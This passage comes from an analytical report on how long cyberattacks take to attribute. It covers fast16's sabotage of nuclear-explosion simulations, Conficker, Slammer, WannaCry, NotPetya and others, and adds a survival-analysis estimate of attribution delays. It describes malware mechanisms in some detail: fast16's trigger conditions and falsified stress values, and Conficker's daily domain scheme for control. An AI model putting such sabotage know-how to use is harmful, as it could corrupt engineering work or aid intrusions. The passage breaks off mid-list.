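Symantec's *Fast16* gave the answer the next month. It confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and identified a similar program, AUTODYN, as another. Symantec's researchers then analyzed the conditions that had to be met before fast16 changed anything, much as researchers had done with Stuxnet in 2010.

In LS-DYNA, one of the three methods of tampering begins with the driver checking which equation of state the user has chosen, which is the formula for how a material's pressure changes under compression. The tampering continues only for three equations that describe high explosives. It then waits until certain values in the simulation have reached five times their starting level and the material's density has passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium's density is normally around 19, and according to Symantec it can pass 30 only under the kind of shock that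 a nuclear bomb's explosives produce. Car-crash simulations would never meet these conditions, and neither would most simulations of explosions.

Once the density reaches 30, fast16 lowers the stresses that the program calculates, which represent the pressure in the uranium. The reduction starts at zero and grows with density, and it would leave 1% of the true value at a density of 60. If the reduction is linear, the fraction left at density ρ is 1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30)/30, or about 90% at 33, a density that Symantec tested. For AUTODYN, the reduction varies with the software version, and the steepest leaves 10% at a density of 40.

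These conditions leave little doubt that fast16 was built to corrupt simulations of a nuclear explosion. It is less clear what the engineers were supposed to conclude from the results. Zero Day reports that the false figures made the pressure look too low to set off a chain reaction, so that engineers would think a sound design was failing. Albright told Zero Day that they probably wouldn't have noticed a change of 1 to 5%. On the straight-line assumption, though, the LS-DYNA reduction passes 5% at a density of only 31.5. And in Symantec's test the simulated uranium ended up more compressed than it should have been, which could make a design look better than it was. Symantec left open whether the results would have shown a false success, a false failure or just strange numbers. Any of these would have slowed a weapons programme. It would be easy to resolve a forecasting question on whether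 fast16 was meant to sabotage nuclear weapons research, but not one on whether it was meant to make good designs look bad.

The patterns fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different version of the simulation software. At least one group for an older version seems to have been added after a group for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers went back to the old version when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers then added patterns for it. If so, somebody must have been telling the attackers which version the engineers were using.

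### Who was behind it

Neither SentinelOne nor Symantec names a sponsor. The best evidence of who sponsored fast16 is the NSA's own list. If the agency told its hackers to carry on when they came across fast16, it knew about the tool and didn't regard it as a threat. Zero Day takes the context to imply that the NSA or an ally had made it. The list doesn't show whether it was the NSA or one of its many allies.

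Albright is confident that the victim was Iran, because of the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium, though he can't rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. He also says that academic publications show both simulation programs in use in Iran at the time. An often-cited report by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) supports this less than it appears to, because it covers recent Iranian studies rather than those of 2005. There is also some doubt about whether Iran had a weapons programme to sabotage that year. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that the programme had stopped in 2003, while Israeli and German intelligence held that it had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale, mostly on computers, which would have made the simulations a more valuable target.

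If Iran was the target, the United States and Israel are the obvious suspects, because they were already preparing Stuxnet against the same country. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on motive, as Langner's list of four suspects partly did in 2010. SentinelOne also noticed version markers of a type common on Unix systems in the 1970s and 1980s, and took them as a sign of programmers from a government or military background, but many older programmers elsewhere would have had the same habits. No victim has come forward and no official has talked as Sanger's sources did, so the case is censored, with an attribution lag of more than seven months by early December 2026.

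The Chinese security firm Antiy makes the most detailed objections to SentinelOne's account in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*. Antiy praises the technical work but contends that the timing and motives of its publication fit an American campaign of psychological warfare in the Middle East. It also rejects the claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet.

Antiy is right about the five years. SentinelOne's figure covers the time from fast16's creation to Stuxnet's discovery, and even that is slightly under five years. Stuxnet's first known use came about two years after fast16 was built. There may be no gap between the two development programmes, since Stuxnet's control domains date from November 2005 and, according to Antiy, some of its files go back to 2003. Zero Day also describes the two as contemporaries and probably parts of one campaign.

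The complaint about motive is harder to assess, but it matters little to whether the findings are true. SentinelOne can't have invented fast16 to suit the politics of 2026, because the file had been on VirusTotal since 2016 and the name had been public since 2017. Antiy also doesn't dispute who was responsible. It treats fast16 as an American operation, but objects to the idea that such operations began only in 2005, because the NSA set up its hacking unit in 1998.

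Later analysis contradicted much of Antiy's account of fast16's purpose. Antiy treated all three of SentinelOne's candidate programs as real targets and concluded that fast16 was meant to undermine a country's buildings and water management as well as its nuclear engineering. It also described errors so small that they often appeared only beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit. Symantec found much larger changes, and only in simulations of a nuclear explosion. SentinelOne has since dropped PKPM and MOHID as targets too. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* relays the firm's later finding that some of the patterns match those two programs, but the resulting changes are haphazard fragments and are meaningful together only in LS-DYNA. A forecasting question about fast16's targets that allowed resolution from a security firm's first report could therefore have been resolved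 partly incorrectly in April and would have needed correcting within weeks.

### How much AI could shorten the wait

Zero Day reports that Guerrero-Saade tried for years to decipher fast16 before he and Kamluk turned to AI, and that what they found surprised them. Red Sky Alliance describes a smaller role for AI. In its account, Kamluk asked five leading models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to analyse the sample on their own. At best, they misidentified it as a rootkit (malware that hides an intruder's presence), as most human analysts had at first. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were far more useful as assistants. With their help, work that had taken Kamluk three weeks took eight to ten hours, and a less experienced analyst could do it.

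If an expert needed only three weeks, the analysis can't account for much of the delay, because three weeks is well under 1% of the time the file spent on VirusTotal before SentinelOne published. For most of those years nobody was working on it or had much reason to. When the report came out, only one antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged the carrier, and with limited confidence.

AI could therefore help most by examining old files that nobody has time for. It would have to do this with little supervision, and models quickly got better at that during 2026. SentinelOne turned the investigation into a test with eight stages. Models began with the carrier alone, and later received copies of the simulation software and the published reports. GPT-5.5 sometimes worked nonstop for a day or two but never got past the first stage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, finished all eight in each of its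 three runs. According to SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), two of the six model families tested completed the test, and both made real errors on the way.

One of Sol's errors would have mattered a great deal for attribution if it had gone uncorrected. According to Red Sky Alliance, Sol found that some patterns also matched MOHID and PKPM, and suggested that fast16 might be a harmless component for making old programs compatible. Sol then checked whether the matches produced a meaningful sequence of changes, found that they did so only in LS-DYNA, and withdrew the suggestion. A model that skipped this check might have classified the tool as harmless. SentinelOne also already knew that this sample was important, and people chose the model's inputs and reviewed its work. Going through thousands of forgotten files is harder, because most of them are harmless and nobody knows in advance which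 ones aren't.

Analysts examined Stuxnet's code within weeks because it was crashing computers. Nobody ever reported a crash caused by fast16, so its purpose went unrecognized for two decades, although the evidence was in the code from the start. AI may greatly shorten such delays, but it can help less with identifying the sponsor. The public learned who was behind Stuxnet from officials who talked about it. Even a perfect AI analysis of fast16's code would not reveal who ordered it unless the makers left that information in the file.

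## Conficker: arrests and a probable answer, but no convicted author

Within months of Conficker's release, hundreds of specialists were working against it and Microsoft was offering a reward for catching its creator, whereas almost nobody studied fast16 in the years after its release. Eighteen years later, no court has convicted anyone of writing Conficker. Ukrainian criminals probably built it to steal money, but this explanation reached a few government specialists only in 2015 and the general public in 2019.

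Conficker is a worm that spreads between Windows computers and joins them into a botnet. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, gives hourly counts from a network telescope at the research institute SRI International, similar to the one that later recorded Mirai's first scan. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour probed the telescope, which was close to normal. By nine the next morning, the number had reached 115,000 an hour. Conficker got into computers at Britain's Ministry of Defence and in the French and German armed forces. A year after its release, between 5 and 13 million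 computers were infected with one of its early versions.

| Date | Event | Months from 21 November 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2008 | Researchers detect Conficker | 0 |
| 12 February 2009 | Microsoft offers $250,000 for information leading to its creator's arrest | 3 |
| 7 April 2009 | Conficker starts installing fake security software | 5 |
| 23 June 2011 | Ukraine's security service says that a fraud ring used Conficker | 31 |
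| 14 December 2012 | A US court sentences Mikael Sallnert, who handled payments for such a ring | 49 |
| December 2015 | A restricted US government journal publishes an article on Conficker's authors | about 85 |
| 29 June 2019 | The journalist Mark Bowden describes the article in the *New York Times* | 127 |
| Not yet | A court convicts somebody of writing Conficker | over 216 |

### Why the code didn't reveal the purpose

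Researchers could read Stuxnet's target from its code, but Conficker's code contained little more than ways to spread, hide and receive orders. Every day, the infected computers all generated the same new list of 250 web domains and tried to contact them. The botnet's owner could take command by registering one of those domains, for about $10, and leaving a program there for the computers to download and run. Encryption stopped the computers from running anyone else's program. The owner's program could have sent spam, stolen bank passwords or attacked a power grid. Researchers couldn't tell which, because it wasn't in the worm and might not have existed yet.

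The first version did contain one fixed address, which looked like a better clue. Infected computers tried to fetch a file from TrafficConverter.biz, a business that paid hackers to distribute scareware, fake security software that warns people about viruses they don't have and charges to remove them. On 24 November 2008, according to KrebsOnSecurity, the site received more than 83 million requests in 12 hours from at least 179,000 internet addresses, but the file wasn't there. Conficker's authors might have been partners of the business, or competitors who wanted to flood its site or draw the police's attention to it.

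One early theory was that Conficker was a student's experiment that had escaped from a computer science laboratory. The journalist Mark Bowden explains in *The ultimate computer worm?* why later versions ruled this out. The defenders, who organised themselves as the Conficker Working Group, had begun registering the worm's 250 daily domains before its owner could. Whoever controlled it responded with Conficker C, which generated 50,000 domains a day and let infected computers pass updates directly to one another. Somebody was evidently watching the defenders and trying to beat them, which an embarrassed student was unlikely to do.

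That left criminals and governments as suspects, and most of the evidence fitted both. The December 2008 version used MD6, a cryptographic algorithm that researchers had published only that October. This showed that the authors were skilled and followed the field closely, but not whom they worked for. The first version checked for a Ukrainian keyboard and didn't infect computers that had one. Some analysts took this as a sign of a Ukrainian author who didn't want to break local law, though an author from elsewhere could have added the check to mislead them. The next version dropped the check. Other researchers thought the botnet might be a decoy to distract them from more profitable malware, or a test of their defences.

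The botnet's only known use didn't settle the matter either. On 7 April 2009 a new version, Conficker E, began installing a scareware product and Waledac, a program for sending spam. Conficker E was set to delete itself on 3 May. The Rendon Group thought the author had probably rented the botnet to a criminal group, since somebody else had written Waledac. But some analysts suspected the scareware was a diversion, because it seemed too mundane a use for such an elegant worm. Others wondered if the publicity had scared the author into dropping a bigger plan and making some quick money instead.

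### What the arrests and charges were for

In June 2011, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that it had helped the FBI break up a ring that had used Conficker to spread scareware and steal $72 million. According to IT World Canada, the SBU reported 19 raids and interviews with 16 people, but didn't say it had arrested any of them. According to later accounts, Ukrainian police arrested three men. KrebsOnSecurity noticed that the SBU's photograph of the confiscated computers was one it had issued the previous autumn, after arrests in a different case.

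The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement a day earlier, *Department of Justice Disrupts International Cybercrime Rings Distributing Scareware*, describes a ring that caused the same losses and had about 960,000 victims, but never mentions Conficker. The only arrests it reports were of two Latvians from a separate ring, which had spread scareware through an advert on a Minneapolis newspaper's website. When KrebsOnSecurity asked about the worm, an FBI spokeswoman would say only that there were "indications" that a Conficker variant was one of the ways the scareware had reached its victims.

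So even the SBU's claim was about who had used Conficker, not who had written it, and the FBI confirmed only part of that claim. The ring probably didn't depend on the worm. Prosecutors allege that it had been selling scareware since about 2006, two years before Conficker existed, and describe other ways of selling it, such as web pages that pretended to scan the visitor's computer. Conficker E was active for only 26 days, so if the ring did use it, the ring may have rented the botnet for a few weeks without knowing who wrote the worm.

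The convictions that followed were for handling the ring's money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Payment Processor For Scareware Cybercrime Ring Sentenced To 48 Months In Prison* (2012), Danish police arrested Mikael Sallnert, a Swedish businessman, in January 2012. That August he pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and to accessing a protected computer to further a fraud. He had set up credit card processing for the ring, which handled about $5 million between August 2008 and October 2009. In January 2017 a Seattle court gave another payment processor, Alexander Mihailovski of Belarus, the same four-year sentence. He was the second person prosecuted over the scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Belarus Native Involved in Credit Card Processing ‘Scareware’ Scheme Sentenced* (2017). Neither press release mentions Conficker.

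Easily found summaries say that police arrested four men believed to be responsible for Conficker and that one of them went to prison. A forecasting question on whether anyone would go to prison "in connection with Conficker" by the end of 2012 might well have resolved Yes because of Sallnert's prison sentence. The same question about "creating Conficker" should have resolved No, but a resolver who relied on such a summary could have resolved it Yes.

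The criminal case may not be over. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Sergey Kamratov, et al* lists Sallnert and four other men and alleges that the defendants sold scareware until June 2011, but it doesn't accuse them of writing a worm. Antoniuk's *Alleged Ukrainian scareware developer arrested after a decade on the run* reports that Spanish police at Barcelona airport arrested a Ukrainian who had been wanted for more than a decade over a scareware operation with the same dates. The American court calendar, *United States vs Sergey Kamratov et al*, shows that one defendant first appeared in September 2024 and that the judge later moved his trial to September 2025. A trial could produce evidence about who supplied Conficker.

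### The explanation published in 2015

In December 2015 Phillip Porras, Vinod Yegneswaran and Hassen Saidi, who had been among the first researchers to analyze Conficker, published an article that traced Conficker to a group of Ukrainian cybercriminals. It appeared in the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering*, which a working group of US agencies, including the Pentagon and the NSA, issues to a small number of experts with security clearances. The article wasn't classified, but hardly anyone else saw it. Bowden, who had published a book on Conficker in 2011, obtained a copy in 2019 and described it in the *New York Times* on 29 June.

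*Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) quotes the central passages of Bowden's account. Bowden wrote that most experts now believed Conficker's authors were Ukrainian criminals who wanted a platform for theft around the world and succeeded far more than they had hoped or wanted. Thieves avoid attention, and Conficker had attracted so much that it became "too hot to use".

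The Rendon Group had raised this possibility in 2011, and noted that the author didn't seem to have tried very hard to get past the defenders. It also fits the worm's short working life. But if attention did stop the authors, it didn't do so immediately. Four days after Microsoft announced its reward, they released an upgrade that could receive updates without contacting a domain. Conficker C followed within weeks, and they started the scareware campaign in April, just after newspapers around the world had speculated that Conficker would crash the internet on the first of the month.

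Conficker's authors may also have lost control of most of the botnet. The millions of computers with the early versions relied mainly on the daily domains for instructions, and defenders had blocked all of those domains by mid-April 2009. But this can't be the whole explanation, because computers with Conficker C could get instructions from each other. In December 2009, between 300,000 and 400,000 internet addresses still showed infections with that version. Mirai had about as many devices in its early months, and its owners found plenty of paying customers. Conficker's authors apparently left a valuable botnet unused, and fear of getting caught explains that better than the blocked domains do.

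Bowden acknowledged that some experts still disagreed. The most detailed dissent had come in December 2011 from John Bumgarner, a former US intelligence officer at the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a non-profit research group. According to iTnews' *Researcher links Stuxnet virus to Conficker*, he believed that the makers of Stuxnet had also made Conficker. In his account, Conficker infected computers worldwide to hide its real purpose, which was to find machines at strategic sites in Iran and, from 1 April 2009, download Stuxnet onto them. He pointed out that both worms were unusually sophisticated, exploited the same Windows flaw and infected far more computers in Iran than in the United States, and that key dates in their development overlapped. 1 April 2009 was also the thirtieth anniversary of the Islamic republic.

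These links are weak. At least three other pieces of malware exploited the same flaw before Conficker did. The Rendon Group suggests that infections were heavy in parts of the developing world because many people there used counterfeit copies of Windows and rarely patched them, and the same may have been true of Iran. Dozens of researchers spent months on Conficker without connecting it to an attack on Iran, although most had finished before anyone discovered Stuxnet. Dutch intelligence's recruit had installed Stuxnet at Natanz a year before Conficker appeared, so the operation didn't need a worldwide worm to get in, at least the first time.

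Brookings' *A noble quest to beat back a cyber threat* points out that Conficker could have been the work of both criminals and a government, since several states have used cybercriminals to act on their behalf. No public evidence points to such an arrangement in this case, but a question about who paid for the worm would be harder to resolve than one about who wrote it.

### Whether the answer is "never"

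People often describe Conficker as a mystery that nobody ever solved. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a solution, and on who has to know it:

| What the question requires | When it was met | Time from discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A police statement that a particular ring used Conficker | June 2011 | 2 years 7 months |
| An account of the authors that readers with a security clearance can see | December 2015 | 7 years |
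| The same account in the press | June 2019 | 10 years 7 months |
| A conviction for writing Conficker | Not by December 2026 | over 18 years |

Only the last row supports "never", and even there "not yet" would be more accurate, so the case is censored by that standard. The reward also seems to have gone unclaimed. *What we've learned from 10 years of the Conficker mystery*, from the Finnish security firm F-Secure, quotes its terms, which covered the arrest and conviction of anyone behind the worm's "creation and/or distribution". F-Secure knew of nobody who had collected it in almost ten years. That is weak evidence that the 2011 operation missed the people behind Conficker, since the police may have found the ring without a tip from anyone eligible for the reward.

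The leading theory changed little over this time. At a security conference in 2009, members of the Working Group named Ukraine as the worm's probable origin, and by 2011 most specialists thought that an Eastern European gang had built it. A forecaster who bet on Ukrainian criminals in 2009 would have agreed with Bowden's article ten years later. The 2015 article made experts more confident in this view, but the public knows it mainly through Bowden's description and can't easily check its evidence.

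Investigators may have known more, and much earlier. At that 2009 conference, the Working Group's members withheld some technical findings to avoid warning the authors. Two years later Bowden told PBS NewsHour that the public still didn't know who had created Conficker, but that he thought "the FBI maybe does know" and hadn't been able to catch them. He was guessing, but the bureau would have had reasons to keep quiet. Naming a suspect the police can't reach mostly helps him destroy evidence and avoid countries that might extradite him. The American court records on the scareware ring were still under seal when the SBU made its announcement. Ramses Martinez, a security director at the internet company VeriSign, doubted that police could arrest the authors even if somebody identified them, because breaking into computers wasn't a crime in many countries.

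F-Secure belonged to the Working Group and had tracked Conficker from the start. Yet in an article published as 2019 began, three years after the restricted journal had published its answer, the firm wrote that the mystery "has never been truly solved" and that nobody could say for sure what the worm was for. It mentioned a possible lead, Peter Levashov, who had pleaded guilty in 2018 to running a different botnet and whom some experts connected with Conficker. Anyone resolving a forecasting question that month would have found F-Secure's article with a quick search. The journal article would have supported a different answer, but the resolver would have needed a security clearance, or a source like Bowden's, to learn that it existed.

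## Attribution lags across many incidents, and what lengthens them

The table gives the lags in months for Mirai, Stuxnet, fast16 and Conficker. The count starts at public discovery, except for Mirai, where it starts at the outage of Krebs's site. A dash means nobody had given that kind of answer by 5 December 2026.

| Malware | Fact | Press report | Finding by researchers | US or British government | Conviction or guilty plea |
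|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | author | 4 | – | 15 | 15 |
| Mirai | sponsor of the attack on Krebs | – | – | – | – |
| Mirai | intent | 4 | – | 15 | 15 |
| Stuxnet | author and sponsor | 23 | – | – | – |
| Stuxnet | intent | 3 (plant unclear) | 5 | – | – |
| fast16 | author and sponsor | – | – | – | – |
| fast16 | intent | under 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Conficker | author | 127 | 85 (restricted journal) | – | – |
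| Conficker | intent | 127 | 85 (restricted journal) | – | – |

Conficker has no row for a sponsor because there is no public evidence that anyone other than its authors sponsored it. The dashes also represent waits, which have so far lasted more than 7 months for fast16, 122 for Mirai, 197 for Stuxnet and 216 for Conficker.

The press column has the shortest lags but the weakest answers. Its fast16 entry, under a month, comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*, which covered SentinelOne's report and described the tool as apparently designed to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. That claim went further than SentinelOne's report, and Iran as the target is still only an inference.

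### How typical the four cases are

These cases are famous partly because they were puzzling, so most attributions may well come faster. The best source for checking this is EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, which covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. Each day the project gathers reports from more than 220 sources and 600 Twitter accounts, and it codes each incident on 60 variables. A separate file lists the attributions, since one incident can have several.

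According to EuRepoC, most attributions come within four months of an incident's start, but a significant number come much later, some after 50 months or more. Attributions tend to come soonest when attackers name themselves or officials talk to the press, while official statements and legal action take longest. EuRepoC doesn't give a median for each form of attribution, so a forecaster can't tell from this ranking whether an indictment usually comes months or years after a leak.

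The four-month figure is less reassuring for a question with a one-year deadline than it sounds, because it counts attributions rather than incidents. An incident that nobody has attributed is left out, while one that several governments have attributed counts several times. EuRepoC believes that the vast majority of its incidents are attributed at some point. Yet *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026), EuRepoC's review of attacks on the European Union, refers to a pattern of most incidents being unattributed. Perhaps many of the 2025 incidents were too recent to have been attributed when the review came out in February 2026. If so, the four-month figure describes the incidents that are attributed early.

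The figure also includes attackers who name themselves. Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, routinely do this. Rottinger and colleagues found public attributions to such groups for 23 of the 41 ransomware attacks they recorded in EU countries in 2025. Most of these attributions don't include a country, so they would be little help with a question about a government. They can also be incomplete. After ransomware disrupted at least seven major European airports in September 2025, a gang called Everest claimed to have broken into the software supplier but denied deploying any ransomware. Reports from European and British cyber agencies suggest another attacker may have been inside at the same time.

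Undiscovered incidents are missing from the data, and discovery can take a long time. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) examined 150 incidents whose exact discovery time was recorded in a public database. Victims took 198 days on average to discover the attack, and one took six years. Only a third of the attacks were discovered within 60 days. News coverage can take longer. In EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker*, which covers outlets in nine EU countries, the average report appears eight months after the incident starts, and the slowest took nine years.

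EuRepoC's lags include this hidden period, which can account for nearly all of the lag, as it did for Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. According to *The Attribution Dividend* (2024), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, the group had been active since mid-2021. Microsoft first disclosed it on 24 May 2023, alongside an advisory from the United States and its closest intelligence partners. The lag is therefore about two years when measured from the first intrusions and roughly zero when measured from public disclosure.

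EuRepoC also reports that attribution is getting faster on average. This may be true, but the average would fall even if nothing had changed, because recent attacks that will take many years to attribute don't count toward it yet. By the end of 2026, an attack from 2010 could have taken 16 years to attribute, but one from 2024 could have taken three at most. EuRepoC partly acknowledges this, noting that old operations still awaiting attribution can change its averages.

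### Five more cases

Five other well-known incidents have clear dates. For consistency, the table counts only statements by the American or British government, including criminal charges.

| Malware or campaign | Became public | First US or British attribution | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer | 25 January 2003 | none | over 286 |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 27 October 2017, to North Korea | 5.5 |
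| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018, to the Russian military | 7.7 |
| Olympic Destroyer | 9 February 2018 | 19 October 2020, to Russian military intelligence | 32.3 |
| SolarWinds | December 2020 | 15 April 2021, to Russia's foreign intelligence service | 4 |

WannaCry encrypted the files on some 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to unlock each one. Eichensehr notes that the press was reporting clues pointing to North Korea three days after it appeared. A British minister named the country in October, without giving evidence, and six governments made coordinated statements in December. Four years after the attack, Bendiek and Schulze still considered the motive unclear in *Attribution* (2021), a study of European responses to five cyberattacks. The attack caused around $4 billion in damage, but victims had paid only about $35,000 in ransom, a strange result for professional criminals.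 Some analysts suspected that the real aim was to embarrass the NSA, whose stolen hacking tool WannaCry used.

The attribution lag for NotPetya was four days, eight months or more than three years, depending on which attribution is counted. Ukraine's security service accused its Russian counterparts on 1 July 2017, and Britain and the United States blamed Russia in February 2018. In October 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced an indictment of six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The indictment accuses four of them of developing parts of NotPetya. No official document had named any alleged developers until then, 1,210 days after the attack, and the charges remain unproven.

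Two of the four are also accused of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer, which disrupted thousands of computers used to run the 2018 Winter Olympics.

SolarWinds was an espionage campaign that got into organisations through a widely used network-management program. An American security firm disclosed it in December 2020, according to Defense Daily's *White House Attributes SolarWinds Hack To Russian Agency*. The White House named the Russian agency responsible in *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) and expressed "high confidence" in the finding.

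SQL Slammer is the oldest of the five and the only one still unattributed. The worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. Two days later, *Slammer Source Code Provides Clues* (Fisher, 2003) reported strong indications, based on signatures in the code, that the worm derived from the work of an obscure Chinese hacking group. But that summer, *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found no identifying signatures, and nobody had claimed the worm. Five years later, the researcher who had discovered the flaw that Slammer exploited thought he could see two people's styles in the code, according to *So, Who Wrote the Slammer Worm?* (Naraine, 2008), which might have helped to test a suspect if there had been one. A later history by Red Hot Cyber still lists both the author and the purpose as unknown.

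### Including the cases without an answer

Together with the four main cases, this makes nine incidents. Five have an official American or British answer, with a median lag of 7.7 months. That median excludes the four incidents that still have no such answer, three of them after more than 16 years.

The Kaplan-Meier method includes them. Medical researchers use it to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The estimated share of incidents still unattributed after time t is

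S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ),

with one factor for each time tᵢ, up to t, at which somebody attributed an incident. Here dᵢ is the number of incidents attributed at that time and nᵢ is the number still waiting just before it. A censored incident counts towards n for as long as people have been waiting for an answer, and then drops out without counting as an attribution.

| Months from public discovery | What happens | Incidents waiting just before | Estimated share still unattributed |
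|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | SolarWinds gets an answer | 9 | 89% |
| 5.5 | WannaCry gets an answer | 8 | 78% |
| just over 7 | fast16 drops out | 7 | 78% |
| 7.7 | NotPetya gets an answer | 6 | 65% |
| 14.7 | Mirai gets an answer | 5 | 52% |
| 32.3 | Olympic Destroyer gets an answer | 4 | 39% |
| 197 to 286 | Stuxnet, Conficker and SQL Slammer drop out | 3 | 39% |

When Mirai gets an answer, for example, it is one of five incidents still without one, so the estimated share without an answer falls by a fifth, from 65% to 52%. That share first drops below half at 32 months, making the estimated median four times the median of the answered cases alone. Using Ukraine's accusation for NotPetya, which came after four days, would not change the estimated median.

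However, the 32-month median is not a reliable forecast. With nine incidents, the usual 95% confidence interval for the final 39% runs from about 5% to 73%. Adding one incident whose answer came in the first month would cut the median to 15 months. The sample is also hand-picked. Slammer and Conficker are on the list largely because they are famous mysteries, and a list of routine ransomware attacks would look very different.

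The method also assumes that a censored incident is as likely to get an answer later as any other incident that has waited as long. This is doubtful for Stuxnet and fast16, because the United States is the leading suspect in both. An official American answer would probably have to be a confession, which more time makes only slightly more likely.

### Why answers come late

Investigators usually identify an attacker by comparing an attack with earlier ones. According to Bendiek and Schulze, WannaCry used the same passwords for compressed files as the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the US government had already blamed on North Korea. Its internet addresses and encryption methods were similar too. The American charges that followed drew on about 1,000 email and social media accounts. Slammer, by contrast, was only 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. Moore and colleagues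 couldn't even guess the author's native language, because the code contained no variable names. They did find two programming mistakes in the way it chose its targets, and judged the author decent but not remarkable, a description that fits many programmers.

More time may not make an attribution more certain if it only brings more of the same kind of evidence. Bendiek and Schulze suggest that certainty tends to grow as time passes and more is known about an incident. But *ARCANE* (2026) found no steady improvement in accuracy when it tested a statistical method for recognising the same attacker across different campaigns in a simulation covering 18 months. The method's average confidence stayed between about 0.15 and 0.20, far below the 0.85 required for a firm attribution. The simulated attackers were sophisticated and behaved too much alike for more data of the same kind to help tell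 them apart. A simulation can't show how real investigations go, but the result fits the Mirai and Stuxnet cases, where those responsible were identified through a different kind of evidence, such as a reused email address or an official willing to talk.

Attackers can also plant misleading evidence. Olympic Destroyer's makers tried to make the attack look North Korean. In the announcement of the charges, quoted by SecureWorld, American officials said that the attempt had failed and that security researchers had ultimately attributed the malware to the Russian group Sandworm. Investigators still had a false lead to rule out. NotPetya's makers disguised their motive by having the malware demand a $300 ransom, like ordinary criminal software. Researchers discovered only later that it permanently destroyed data. If a forecasting question about motive had been resolved on the first reports, the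 answer would have been extortion, but Bendiek and Schulze conclude that the purpose was sabotage aimed at Ukraine.

Intent can be hard to establish even when the culprit is known, especially if the attackers have broken in but done nothing else yet. SWP argues that sabotage attracts more public attributions than espionage because its visible effects create pressure for an answer. Those effects also help show what the attacker wanted. Volt Typhoon had mostly just kept hidden access to American infrastructure. Microsoft had only moderate confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt that infrastructure, although the governments' advisory had linked the group to China the same day.

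Jurisdiction matters most where a question requires a conviction. The GRU officers charged over NotPetya are Russian nationals, and a trial is unlikely while they stay in Russia. Even catching the suspects may not lead to a conviction. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four GRU agents in The Hague with equipment for hacking the Wi-Fi network of the world's chemical weapons watchdog. The agents had diplomatic passports, and the Dutch put them on a plane to Russia the next day. Bendiek and Schulze call this their clearest case of attribution, since the men's phone records led straight to GRU headquarters, yet the Netherlands never charged them.

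Attribution is delayed further when several governments have to agree. The European Union can impose sanctions for a cyberattack only if all its members consent, and few of them can investigate an attack themselves. It imposed its first such sanctions in July 2020, more than three years after WannaCry and NotPetya. After hackers broke into the German parliament's network in 2015, the head of Germany's domestic intelligence agency suggested within months that a foreign service was responsible, and a year later he blamed the Russian state. The EU imposed sanctions over the attack in October 2020. A question about "official attribution" could have resolved at any of these points.

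### When governments know but don't say

The Dutch government waited 174 days before it told the public about the four agents. It revealed the operation and the culprits together, so the attribution lag from public discovery was zero, even though officials had known who was responsible all along. According to press accounts that Bendiek and Schulze cite, Dutch intelligence broke into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and watched the hackers through their building's security cameras. The public didn't learn of this until early 2018.

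A government may have good reasons to delay naming an attacker. An accusation can reveal how the government identified them, provoke retaliation, or come at a bad moment in a diplomatic crisis. Prosecutors also keep charges sealed for a time. American prosecutors filed a complaint against a North Korean programmer over WannaCry in June 2018, but it stayed sealed until September.

In a chapter called *Time*, Clement Guitton, who studies the politics of attribution, draws on such cases to argue that where national security is involved, the number of days that have passed matters less than whether outside circumstances make it politically appropriate to accuse somebody. That moment may never come, even after a violent act of sabotage to which the public expects a response. Guitton therefore considers it misleading to treat attribution in these cases the usual way, as a slow technical task that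 governments should speed up so that they can respond before circumstances change.

The official statements in the table fit this argument fairly well. The United States named the SolarWinds culprit on the day it announced sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomatic staff. Six governments coordinated their statements on WannaCry, months after security firms had published the main technical links. Eichensehr records that the White House planned to release its NotPetya statement at the same time as Britain's but delayed it because of a school shooting in Florida.

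Guitton's argument applies mainly to questions that require a government to accuse another state. No government is known to be withholding the name of Slammer's author, for example, and the evidence may not exist. Security firms and journalists can also publish without waiting for a diplomatic opening, which is why SWP calls technical attribution the "fast track". It gives the example of Switzerland, which described a break-in at the defence company RUAG as the work of a known espionage group and focused on the technical findings. Faster analysis could bring a security firm's report forward by months without changing the date of the official statement.

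Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, use game theory to work out when a victim should make an accusation. In their model an attacker may or may not be "vulnerable", meaning that public blame would hurt it. The victim may or may not be "knowledgeable", meaning that it can tell whether blame would hurt. It then has to choose between blame and silence, and the payoffs are as follows:

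- Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain of g.
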